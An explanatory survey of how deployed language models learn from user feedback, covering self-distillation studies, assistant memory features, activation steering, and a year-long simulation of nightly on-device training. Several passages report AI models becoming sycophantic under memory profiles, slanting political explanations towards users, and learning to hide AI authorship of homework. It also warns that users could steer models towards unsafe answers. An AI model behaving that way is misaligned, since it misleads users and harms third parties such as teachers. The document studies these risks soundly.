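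*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with training, using a different kind of feedback. Models played simple text games, such as Sokoban, where the player has to push a box onto a target, without knowing the rules. After a batch of games, the model wrote down general lessons about the rules and good strategy. The researchers then used self-distillation to train the model to play without the lessons as it would have played with them.

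| What Qwen3-4B learned from in Sokoban | Games won with it in the prompt | Games won after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5% | – |
| Full records of past games | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Written lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |

Training on the lessons worked better than putting them in the prompt, while training on full game records achieved almost nothing. Lessons in the prompt also filled up the context, so adding more eventually stopped helping. Once the lessons were trained into the weights, the model could start a new list, and repeating the cycle brought further gains.

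A lesson also has to suit the model that uses it. In another game, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 31.1% of the time after training on its own lessons and 22.7% after training on lessons from a larger model. No human users took part, and games give much clearer feedback than people do. But written lessons have a practical advantage over raw replies, because a developer can read them before they affect the weights.

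In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training directly against saved notes. They worked with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and combined scores with self-distillation. A judge model reads each user reply and scores the previous answer +1, 0 or −1. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint, and the model learns from the difference the hint makes. Hints carry more information than scores, but they exist only when the user explains what to change, while scores are available after almost every turn.

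The three simulated users were a student doing homework, a teaching assistant grading it, and a teacher writing comments. The table shows the average number of sessions each method needed before the assistant's first answer suited the user three times in a row. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that leave the weights unchanged.

| Method | All users together | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
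| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training was no faster than saving notes for a single user, but it was faster when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the three goals are related, so progress on one helps the others. The users also had different jobs, so the model could infer from the request whose preferences applied. Two people who wanted opposite things from the same task would be a harder test.

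### How far should a correction reach?

If a user replies "I said YES or NO only", a model trained on that message could learn to answer that question in one word, to follow any instruction about format, to keep answers short for that user, or to keep them short for everyone. Following instructions about format is a good general rule, but keeping answers short for everyone would annoy many people.

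Self-distillation doesn't explicitly choose between these rules. Here the context contains the original instruction, which makes the narrower rules more likely. But the update changes weights that the model uses in every conversation, and the loss doesn't specify which other conversations it should affect. In the summary test, the context contained nothing about who was asking, so the model would have become concise for anyone. The quick reversal in that test is useful when one person changes their mind, but if two people with opposite tastes shared the model, each could keep undoing the other's corrections.

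Li and colleagues address this with selective self-learning. A single reply often mixes several kinds of feedback, so their system first splits it into separate points. In their example, a user corrects a fact, points out a length limit, suggests an analogy from the kitchen, and asks for an unrelated poem. The system then compares each point with the original request:

- **Fix:** Every fully correct answer would have to meet this point, as with the fact and the length limit.
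- **Spec:** The point is compatible with the request, but a correct answer could do without it, as with the kitchen analogy.
- **Null:** The point gives no reliable guidance on the original request, as with the poem.

A point is a Fix if every fully correct answer to the request satisfies it, and a Spec if only some do. Which one it is depends on the request as well as the point's wording. "Make it shorter" is a Fix if the user had set a limit of 100 words and the answer ran to 300, but a Spec if the user had set no limit.

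Fixes train an adapter called the Generalist through self-distillation, which changes the model's default behaviour. Specs train a second adapter, the Specialist, which reads the request and the Generalist's draft and decides whether the draft needs refinement. If it does, the Specialist writes a brief note and the Generalist revises the draft once; otherwise the draft is left unchanged. Null points train neither adapter.

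On real feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B from 44.5 to 47.7 on AlpacaEval and from 82.6 to 86.4 on IFEval, with almost no change on MMLU-Pro. When Li and colleagues sent Fixes and Specs through the Generalist together, the scores were 44.6 and 82.9, barely above the untrained model. This is good evidence that how widely a correction applies matters as much as its content. The Specialist also had to learn when to leave a draft unchanged. Without examples of drafts that needed no change, the IFEval score fell to 72.2.

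Only 19% of the points in the real feedback were Fixes, while 43% were Specs and 38% were Null. Plain self-distillation treats them all alike, which may help explain why it did badly on the same data. The sorting is imperfect. Another language model checked a sample of the labels on real feedback and agreed with about 84% of them.

The method also has no category for one person's preferences. It separates changes that should become the default from changes that depend on the task, and it instructs the Specialist not to assume preferences it can't observe. Adapting to a user who always likes kitchen analogies would still require a persona, saved notes or a personal adapter. A complete system would have to sort replies more finely, perhaps as follows.

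| User's reply | Whom it should affect | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932, not 1923." | Everyone, if it is true | Shared weights or a store of facts |
| "I said YES or NO only." | Anyone who gives such an instruction | Shared weights |
| "I always want short answers." | This user | Persona, memory or personal adapter |
| "Make this email more formal." | This task | Current context |

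Even a careful reader can't always tell a one-time request from a lasting preference, since a user who asks for one formal email may want all their emails to be formal. Waiting to see whether the user repeats the request would be safer than changing the weights immediately, but slower.

### When the user is wrong

All these methods assume that the user's reply points towards a better answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users can instead encourage evasive, misleading or prohibited answers, and that someone could steer a personalised model towards unsafe behaviour over time. They write that self-distillation "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". Replies can also mislead when a polite user thanks the assistant for an answer that failed.

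Their own theory points to the same problem. They show that, under strong assumptions about users and models, a whole answer's average advantage equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a correction term. They acknowledge that the assumptions are unrealistic. Even if the result held exactly, it would mean only that the method gives users what they like, and Williams and colleagues had already shown how badly that can go when some users like harmful advice.

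Self-distillation has a safeguard that ratings lack, because the effect of a user's reply depends on how the model responds to it. Suppose a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the model would still answer "Canberra" after reading this, the word's probability hardly changes and training has little effect. If the probability instead falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the advantage is about −0.86, and training makes the correct answer less likely even for users who apply no pressure. The weakened model also supplies the next hindsight policy, so repeated pressure might lower the probability further each time. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the general risk but report no experiment that measures it.

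The OpenClaw experiment includes a mild example of a questionable preference. The simulated student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, and objected to bold text and numbered lists. The model learned to leave them out after 11.6 sessions on average. In the joint test, the same model also helped the teaching assistant grade homework and the teacher comment on it. Each user's replies trained the model to satisfy that user, and no part of the reward reflected the teacher's interest in knowing who had done the work.

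Wang and colleagues add that a model trained on one person's conversations may store private information in its weights, which would make it a target for attackers. They call for stronger filtering of training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the text that introduces the user's reply, so that the model could, for instance, accept corrections of style but not false claims. This would be easy to try, but it would work only if the model followed the principles under pressure. A model that gives up the answer "Canberra" when a user insists may not follow them.

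## Memory: adapting an assistant whose weights stay fixed

An assistant can also adapt to a user without training. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do this through memory, which agents can use to record lessons from their work.

### From a passing remark to a note

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system into three steps. Extraction turns a conversation into short snippets of text, retrieval selects snippets for a new conversation, and formatting inserts them into the context. For example, if someone asking about a recipe mentions that they have stopped eating meat, the system saves "User is vegetarian". When they ask for a restaurant two weeks later, the system places that note above the question, and the model reads it with the rest of the context.

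Some assistants give the model everything they have saved about a user, followed by the new question, instead of selecting relevant snippets. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial assistants increasingly work this way. This method is simple and never leaves out a relevant note, but every note can affect every answer.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, explains how ChatGPT's memory has changed. The first version, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes went stale, so a user could still get suggestions for dinner in Singapore after returning home. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and rewrites the memory. The 2026 version can update the record of a planned trip to say that it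 happened in the past, after its date passes.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results for the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's memory. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following of preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These gains are large, but the 2026 version still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests.

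Claude now saves notes during the chat, each a short file on one topic, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version summarised conversations once a day. Claude can also search past chats when a user asks about them. Gemini stores facts that users enter or ask it to remember. According to a Google help page, Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can also draw on Gmail, Google Photos, and search and YouTube history. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic offers a tool that lets the model read and write files in a directory the developer controls.

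The products also differ in what they save. By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, and it never saves government ID numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory.

### Reading and deleting what an assistant has saved

The table draws on the companies' help pages, including Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

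| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where users can read it | A memory summary or a list of saved memories | A list of topics in the settings | A list of saved facts in the settings |
| Does that show everything? | No, the summary leaves out some details | Yes, according to Anthropic | No, past chats and connected apps are separate |
| Sign that an answer used it | Sources under the reply, which may be incomplete | Links to any past chats it used | A label under the reply, which is occasionally wrong |
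| If the user deletes only the original chat | A separate saved memory can remain | The memory remains | A connected app may still supply the fact |

Deleting a fact takes more work than most people would expect. To make ChatGPT forget a divorce, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat, and any file or connected app that mentions it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less but deletes nothing. Claude's older memory dropped information when the user deleted the conversation it came from, whereas the new one keeps the note until the user deletes that too. The new notes are easier to correct, though. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which a user can fix in one file for every later conversation.

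Saved text can also influence the weights. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. Deleting a note afterwards would not undo any training that had already used it.

### Learning from a verdict or a correction

Remembering that a user is vegetarian doesn't make an assistant better at difficult work. In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested whether an agent with fixed weights could improve by saving lessons after each task. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they used.

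The agent handled customer service for an imaginary bank, in a public benchmark called τ-bench. In each of 97 tasks, a simulated customer made a request, and the agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and then take the right actions. A program checked whether the bank's database ended up in the correct state. The agent attempted every task once before starting a second round, and there were four rounds in all. Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions:

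- no memory, where the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts
- a one-bit verdict, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded
- a correction, where the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, with a list of how its own actions had differed

After each attempt with feedback, the agent wrote a rule to its memory in the form "when this happens, do that". When an attempt failed and the feedback gave only that verdict, the rule could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. In later conversations, the agent had to decide for itself whether to search these rules.

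| Model and feedback | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, verdict | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, correction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correction | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

The verdict multiplied the success rate of Mistral Large, an open-weight model, by 1.6, and the correction multiplied it by 2.6. The correction multiplied Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 1.6. To save money, Tablan and colleagues did not test the verdict alone on Sonnet.

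A correction is much more useful than a verdict. Suppose a task depends on one choice among 20 equally plausible actions. After a failure, a verdict rules out only one action, which raises the chance of guessing right next time from 5% to 5.3%, whereas a correction identifies the right action. In the experiment, Mistral Large without memory never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of those at least once with corrections, but only 5 with verdicts.

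Verdicts did better than corrections on one measure, consistency. After solving a task, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% with corrections. This may be because an agent that gets only verdicts has to find each solution itself, so the tasks it solves are ones it could nearly do already.

Unlike weights, the notes also worked for a different model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when given the notes Sonnet had built up from corrections, which was better than Mistral did with its own notes and better than Sonnet did with none. Sonnet gained less from Mistral's notes, which raised its success rate to 31.4%.

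These are good results for a method that needs no training, but the feedback in the experiment was always right. A real bank's customers may approve a wrong answer or never reply. Tablan and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so how much the results would vary between runs is unknown.

### When a memory profile makes a model agree

OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI. They made an average of 90 queries each, and their conversations averaged 34,416 tokens.

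The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the poster had. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student could have sent them, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its classifications matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

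Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that a language model condensed from that history. The table gives the sycophancy rate without context and the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No context | With full history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
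| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore find no fault with the user in roughly three-quarters of replies. Surprisingly, the short profile had more effect than the whole history it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its answer. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length raised Llama 4 Scout's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9.

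The study also tested whether models slant political explanations towards the user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history, and the student rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference, but the explanations moved towards the student's views when the model could infer those views correctly. The shift was a quarter to half a point where the student called the model's guess "very accurate". A model can evidently slant an explanation towards a reader's views without agreeing with anything the reader has said.

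A sample of 38 students and ten stories can't represent the public or the full range of advice. The researchers built the memory profiles with a simple method they could run themselves, because companies don't let outsiders test their products' memory directly. Newer models have also superseded all five models in the study, and GPT 5.1, the most recent of the five, was the only one that neither kind of user context affected.

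### How a correction gets lost

Later tests suggest that the problem persists. Bensal and colleagues made simulated users express a mistaken belief in conversation, then asked the model a question for which that belief suggested a wrong answer. They looked only at questions the model could answer correctly without any context, and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer.

On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when given the whole earlier conversation. When given notes from a memory system instead, it switched 18.1% of the time with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0, one of the systems from the OpenClaw comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

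Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, because a system may save a user's false claim but drop the assistant's reply disputing it. The claim then appears unchallenged in the next model's context. When the researchers made the assistant more critical in the original conversation, Mem0's rate hardly changed, while Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, apparently because its notes included some of the criticism. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

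The same mechanism helps when the user is right. Given notes from a user with a correct belief, models that had been wrong changed to the right moral answer 72–87% of the time. An assistant that ignored its notes would lose these corrections. Bensal and colleagues got better results when the system's memory included the assistant's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues found a smaller effect. They tested 14 models and counted agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction or doubt. A matching user profile placed just before the question raised such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The users were invented and the questions differed from those in the student study, so the smaller figure doesn't prove that models have improved.

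### Notes that should not affect an answer

An accurate note can still be wrong to use in an answer. PersistBench (February 2026) tests for this with 500 sets of notes, each paired with a question. Two hundred test whether notes about one part of a user's life affect an unrelated answer, as when a remark about failing exams influences advice about a medical symptom. Another 200 test whether a stored belief makes the model agree with the user when it should be objective. The last 100 contain notes the model should use, so that a model can't score well by ignoring its memory.

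Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, 4% for leakage and 59% for sycophancy, but it failed to use helpful notes properly in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 2% of the helpful-note cases but in 87.5% of the sycophancy cases.

The reported failure rates overstate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The researchers used a search program to find notes and questions that made models fail. They also gave each model three tries and counted a failure if any reply was bad. If the three replies were independent, a 53% failure rate would mean that about 22% of single replies were bad. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models and remedies than for estimating how often models fail in ordinary use.

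One remedy is to show the model only notes that resemble the question. Pulipaka and colleagues scored how similar each note was in meaning to the question and gradually raised the minimum score for including it. At the strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%, making the memory nearly useless. Similarity is a poor guide to relevance. "User is vegetarian" has little in common with "Where should I take my parents on Friday?", but it matters a great deal to the answer. Having a language model choose the notes kept more of the helpful ones, but reduced leakage only to 31% and left sycophancy almost unchanged.

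### UPSHIFT: steering a model without notes

Some preferences are hard to write down. A user may keep asking for the missing steps in an explanation without ever stating a general rule. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to use such requests without turning them into text or changing any weights.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer builds on. UPSHIFT records the hidden state for the model's first answer in a conversation, h₀, and for an answer it gave after the user's feedback, h₁. The difference, d = h₁ − h₀, shows how the feedback changed the model's internal activity. The method then averages these differences over a user's conversations to get one list, v. When the user asks something new, it adds a small multiple of v to the hidden state z at one chosen layer:

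z′ = z + αv

Averaging should remove whatever was particular to one conversation. Suppose an invented model has only two numbers in its hidden state, the first tracking length and the second tracking topic. In three conversations a user asks for shorter answers, and the differences are (−4, 3), (−2, −5) and (−3, 2). Their average is (−3, 0), so the changes of topic cancel out and the preference for shorter answers remains. With α = 0.05, the method adds (−0.15, 0) to each new hidden state. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and a preference is usually spread over many of them.

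The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each had 60 conversations with Qwen3-8B and 60 with the larger Qwen3-32B. A language model that knew the user's profile then compared answers on new topics. The best version of UPSHIFT raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a chess-style score, from 1364 to 1605, and Qwen3-32B's from 1342 to 1592. With gaps of that size, the steered answer should win about 80% of the time. Subtracting v instead of adding it made the answers much worse, so the direction of the change matters.

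It is less clear how personal the improvement was. The users were all simulated, and for five of them the researchers also tried other users' directions. Each user's own direction beat these by 32–72 points on the smaller model and 37–105 on the larger one, much less than the total gain of about 250. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changes that nearly all the users wanted, such as more specific answers.

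Like an adapter, v is unreadable and can only be deleted as a whole. A single direction also can't represent a preference that depends on the task, such as short emails but long reports. The developer needs access to the model's internal activity and may have to recalculate v for each new model, whereas a written note can be given to the new model as it is. Wang and colleagues also warn that users may prefer flattery or unsafe content. If a user objects whenever the model disagrees, the resulting direction could make the model more agreeable on every subject.

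### Can notes replace weight updates?

If memory keeps improving, developers may rarely need to train a model on what it learns from one user or company. If an assistant reserves 200,000 tokens of its context for notes and adds 1,000 a day, the space lasts 200 days. By then, a better model will probably be available to read the same notes and condense them. Longer records can stay in files that the model opens when it needs them. Using notes instead of training also avoids catastrophic forgetting and lets the company inspect a note before anyone relies on it.

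This is an argument against training separate weights for each user or workplace between releases. It still depends on training. Each new release has new weights, and developers can train models to write better notes and to recognise when a note applies.

The main objection is that notes can hold facts and instructions but not skills. A person can read an accurate guide to film editing and still edit badly, and Patel's complaint that GPT-6 cannot replace a video editor fits this view. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) states that when weights are fixed, experience can affect an agent's decisions only through the context. To use a note, the model has to find it, see that it applies, and already be able to do what it describes.

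The banking experiment gives this objection some support. By the fourth round, Mistral Large had received the correct actions after every failure and still solved only 23 of the 97 tasks, while Sonnet solved 48. Notes from earlier tasks also did not help with new ones. On their first attempt at each task, both models did about as well as they did without memory, even late in the round, when the store held notes from most of the other tasks. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule, which is plausible. Even so, the experiment shows only that agents can remember solutions to tasks they have already tried, not that they get better at new banking tasks.

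Other results favour notes. In Dong and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, written lessons in the prompt helped the model win more games, and training on the lessons added only a little. The games were new, so the lessons must have improved the model's play in general. Coding agents can also save procedures for recurring kinds of repair. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) points out the risk that an agent that retrieves a procedure for every task will apply it to kinds of task it hasn't been tested on.

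Notes are probably enough for preferences, facts and procedures that a colleague could explain in a page. These cover much of what people want an assistant to learn, and a company would need a good reason to train them into the weights. Notes are least likely to be enough for a skill that even experts can't fully describe and that is so specific to one job that no general release will include it. To find out whether training works better for such skills, researchers would have to let a model practise one job for months and then test it on problems it had not seen.

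## A year of nightly learning on a small model

Few experiments have followed a model that keeps training on its own work for more than a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated 127 deployments of a small language model that worked by day and trained every night. Most lasted two weeks, and the longest a year. The model learned quickly and kept its skills when a program checked which shopping attempts had succeeded. When it relied on its own judgment or on users' reactions, it often improved for some days and then lost most of what it had gained. The gains from user replies described earlier came mostly from a single round of training, which would not have revealed a later decline.

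### The daily cycle

The model in most runs was Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Kongsilp chose this size because a model on a phone could learn from its owner without sending their conversations to a company. Everything the model learns goes into a LoRA adapter.

Most runs used a 1,000-product version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model attempts 30 requests, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. For each, it searches and clicks until it buys something or reaches the 15-step limit. A purchase scores between 0 and 1, depending on how well its type, features, options and price match the request. A simulated user then reacts.

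A judge selects which attempts to use as training examples. At night, the system trains the adapter to imitate those attempts, along with recent examples from earlier days. Reusing earlier examples this way is called replay, and it is a standard protection against catastrophic forgetting. The updated model is regularly tested on 50 requests that are never used for training, and the test is scored out of 100.

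Kongsilp compared several judges:

- **True outcome:** The judge accepts any purchase that scores at least 0.5. No real product has such a judge.
- **Stated verdict:** A fixed rule accepts an attempt only if the simulated user chose to praise it. The rule never misreads a reaction.
- **The model itself:** The model reviews its own steps and purchase. In one version it also hears what the user said.
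- **Reaction reader:** A separate model reads the request and the user's reaction, but never sees the agent's work. Its weights stay fixed, so the agent's training can't change it.

Some of the differences between judges may come from retries. If any judge except the true outcome rejected a shopping attempt, the model could try once more, and it also trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts.

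### Learning to complete a purchase

The untrained model scored about 13. The table shows average exam scores with the judges Kongsilp tried first.

| Judge | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 62 | 63 |
| Stated verdict | – | 42 |
| The model, hearing the user | 45 | 23 |
| The model alone | 55 | 27 |
| No training | – | 14 |

Each average covers five runs, except the average for the model alone, which covers four because one run crashed. With the stated verdict, the model received at most seven lessons per run, none of them failures. Three of those runs still reached 54–61, while the other two stayed near the starting level.

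Kongsilp tested whether the decline would pass with five new year-long runs of the model that judged itself while receiving user input. Its average score peaked near 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Three of the five runs finished at 0. In a single run judged by the true outcome, the score stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 to the end of the year.

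The model's whole gain came from completing more purchases, and the products it bought matched the requests slightly less well than before. Before training, it bought a product for only 19% of the exam requests, and those purchases scored 67 on average, for an overall score of about 13 (0.19 × 67). After two weeks with the true outcome as judge, it bought something for 99% of requests, and the average purchase scored 63, for an overall score of about 62. The runs that collapsed to 3 or below by day 14 scored so low because the model bought something for only 4% of requests.

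A habit like pressing "Buy Now" may be unusually easy to learn from a few examples and to lose after a few bad ones. Kongsilp acknowledges that the results may not apply to subtler skills.

Changing the adapter did not prevent the decline. Kongsilp tried four designs with the self-judging model that heard the user:

- one adapter that kept training
- one that learned half as fast after every four days
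- a new adapter every two days, with the older ones frozen
- a new adapter every two days, each smaller than the last

All four averages fell from 46–53 on day 7 to 26–38 on day 14. Freezing the older adapters should have protected early lessons from being overwritten, so overwriting alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

The user in those runs was unrealistically plain, responding to each outcome with one fixed kind of sentence or saying nothing. The first version of the reaction reader did fairly well with this user, and four of its five runs were at 34–59 on day 14.

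Kongsilp then made the simulated user behave more like a person. A program chose a behaviour at random, with odds that depended on the outcome and the user's personality, and Google's Gemini put it into words. If the model bought nothing, the user might repeat the request, stay silent or politely give up.

Version 2 of the reader, which Kongsilp had trained on about 48,000 reactions from other kinds of conversation, scored some of these polite exits as approval. In one run, the model failed to buy the loafers and the user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this reply the top score, and the model trained on the failed attempt that night.

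Two of the five runs with version 2 reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to 0–3 on the first day, after learning from one to three polite goodbyes, and never recovered. Once the model stopped buying things, it had almost no successes to learn from. Failed attempts made up 96–100% of all the lessons in those three runs.

Among the 97 two-week shopping runs that learned anything, those with a larger share of failures in their lessons tended to end with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, since a model that has collapsed can supply only failures. The first night gives better evidence because every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 0–3, while none of the other 13 ended that low.

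### Why early mistakes matter most

Version 3 of the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Sarcasm, silence, reluctant acceptance and thanks for the effort don't count as clear verdicts. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, version 3 classified 1.0% of polite goodbyes and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. It also recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for version 2.

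This test makes version 3 look better than it is. Kongsilp built version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, and version 3's labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the reply about the loafers.

Even a strict reader can choose many bad lessons when most attempts fail. In an earlier test on conversations unrelated to shopping, version 3 accepted 44% of the reactions that should count as approval, while wrongly accepting at most 3% of the others. If a reader accepts successes and failures at rates of 44% and 3%, then on a day with 4 successes and 26 failures it accepts, on average, 1.76 successes (4 × 0.44) and 0.78 failures (26 × 0.03). Failures therefore make up about 31% of the lessons (0.78 / 2.54). The table repeats the calculation for other days.

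| Successes in 30 attempts | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of lessons that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.00 | 0.15 | 1% |
| 15 | 6.60 | 0.45 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.78 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 66% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but the share of real successes among the attempts it accepts depends on the model's skill. If a few bad lessons reduce the model from 4 successes a day to 1, most of its next lessons will come from failures, which will make it worse. If it climbs to 15 successes, the same judge will give it mostly good lessons. Small errors can therefore compound over many updates, and luck on the first few nights can decide whether the model improves or gets worse.

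The runs with version 3 fit this account at first. One run learned from a single polite goodbye on the first night and fell to 0. The other four were at 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 the model reached with the true outcome as judge.

### Correct lessons that faded

Those four runs then declined too, to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60. Failures can't easily explain the decline, because they made up only 2–10% of the lessons. By day 60, the model did no better than one that judged itself.

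Clear approval was rare, so the model learned from only 10–13% of its own good attempts. It got about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when attempts were judged by their true outcome. The shortage of lessons may have contributed, but most version 1 runs had even fewer and still held their gains until day 14. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests testing it directly by judging attempts by their true outcome but giving the model only two lessons a day.

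Repetition is another possible cause. In these runs, replay held the latest 40–50 lessons. At 20 lessons a day, new ones replace the whole set in two or three days. At two a day, each lesson stays for about three weeks, so the model trains repeatedly on attempts by much older versions of itself. Those attempts become less on-policy as the model changes. Kongsilp did not test this explanation, and the version 1 runs ended too soon to show whether they would have faded too.

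### Customers who could not see the result

The user in the shopping experiment always knew whether the purchase was right, but customers often can't tell whether a request was handled correctly, as with the hidden failures in Williams and colleagues' simulated bookings. Kongsilp tested this situation with τ²-bench, an extension of the customer-service benchmark used in the banking experiment. The model practised on airline and retail requests, and its exams also included telecom requests, which it had not practised. Gemini played the customer and saw the conversation but not the company's database.

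In one case, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and wrote, "That is all I needed." Version 3 correctly classified this as sincere approval, so it selected the failure as a lesson. Of all the lessons it selected, 80% were failures for which customers had thanked the agent.

The table shows the percentage of exam tasks that the model completed before training and after 30 days.

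| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, reaction reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, reaction reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

Each row averages three runs, and changes of less than about 10 points could be noise. The experiment also had no run without training for comparison. The clearest difference is in airline tasks, where the larger model ended at 35% with the true outcome as judge and 2% with the reaction reader.

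Interpreting the customers' words more accurately would not have helped much, because they did not contain the missing information. Kongsilp suggests watching for later events, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking. These could reveal failures the customer had missed, though only after a delay.

Telecom scores fell sharply even when every lesson was a real success. About three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often, so training may have narrowed the model towards what it could already do. This looks like catastrophic forgetting, but Kongsilp treats it as an observation, not an established cause, because there were only three runs.

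### How common is catastrophic forgetting?

Forgetting is often milder in ordinary training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models before and after common kinds of further training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and usually lower in larger models. They counted questions that a model answered correctly before training but got wrong afterwards, because average accuracy can hide losses. If a model forgets ten answers and learns ten others, its accuracy stays the same.

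Those models were larger than Kongsilp's, and most had trained on broader material than one day's customer requests. Size matters because it limits how much a model can store. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained on a great deal of text have little spare capacity, so new information displaces old. It notes that developers may train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 7–20 that makes the best use of computing power during training. A model made for a phone is likely to be near the high end of that range.

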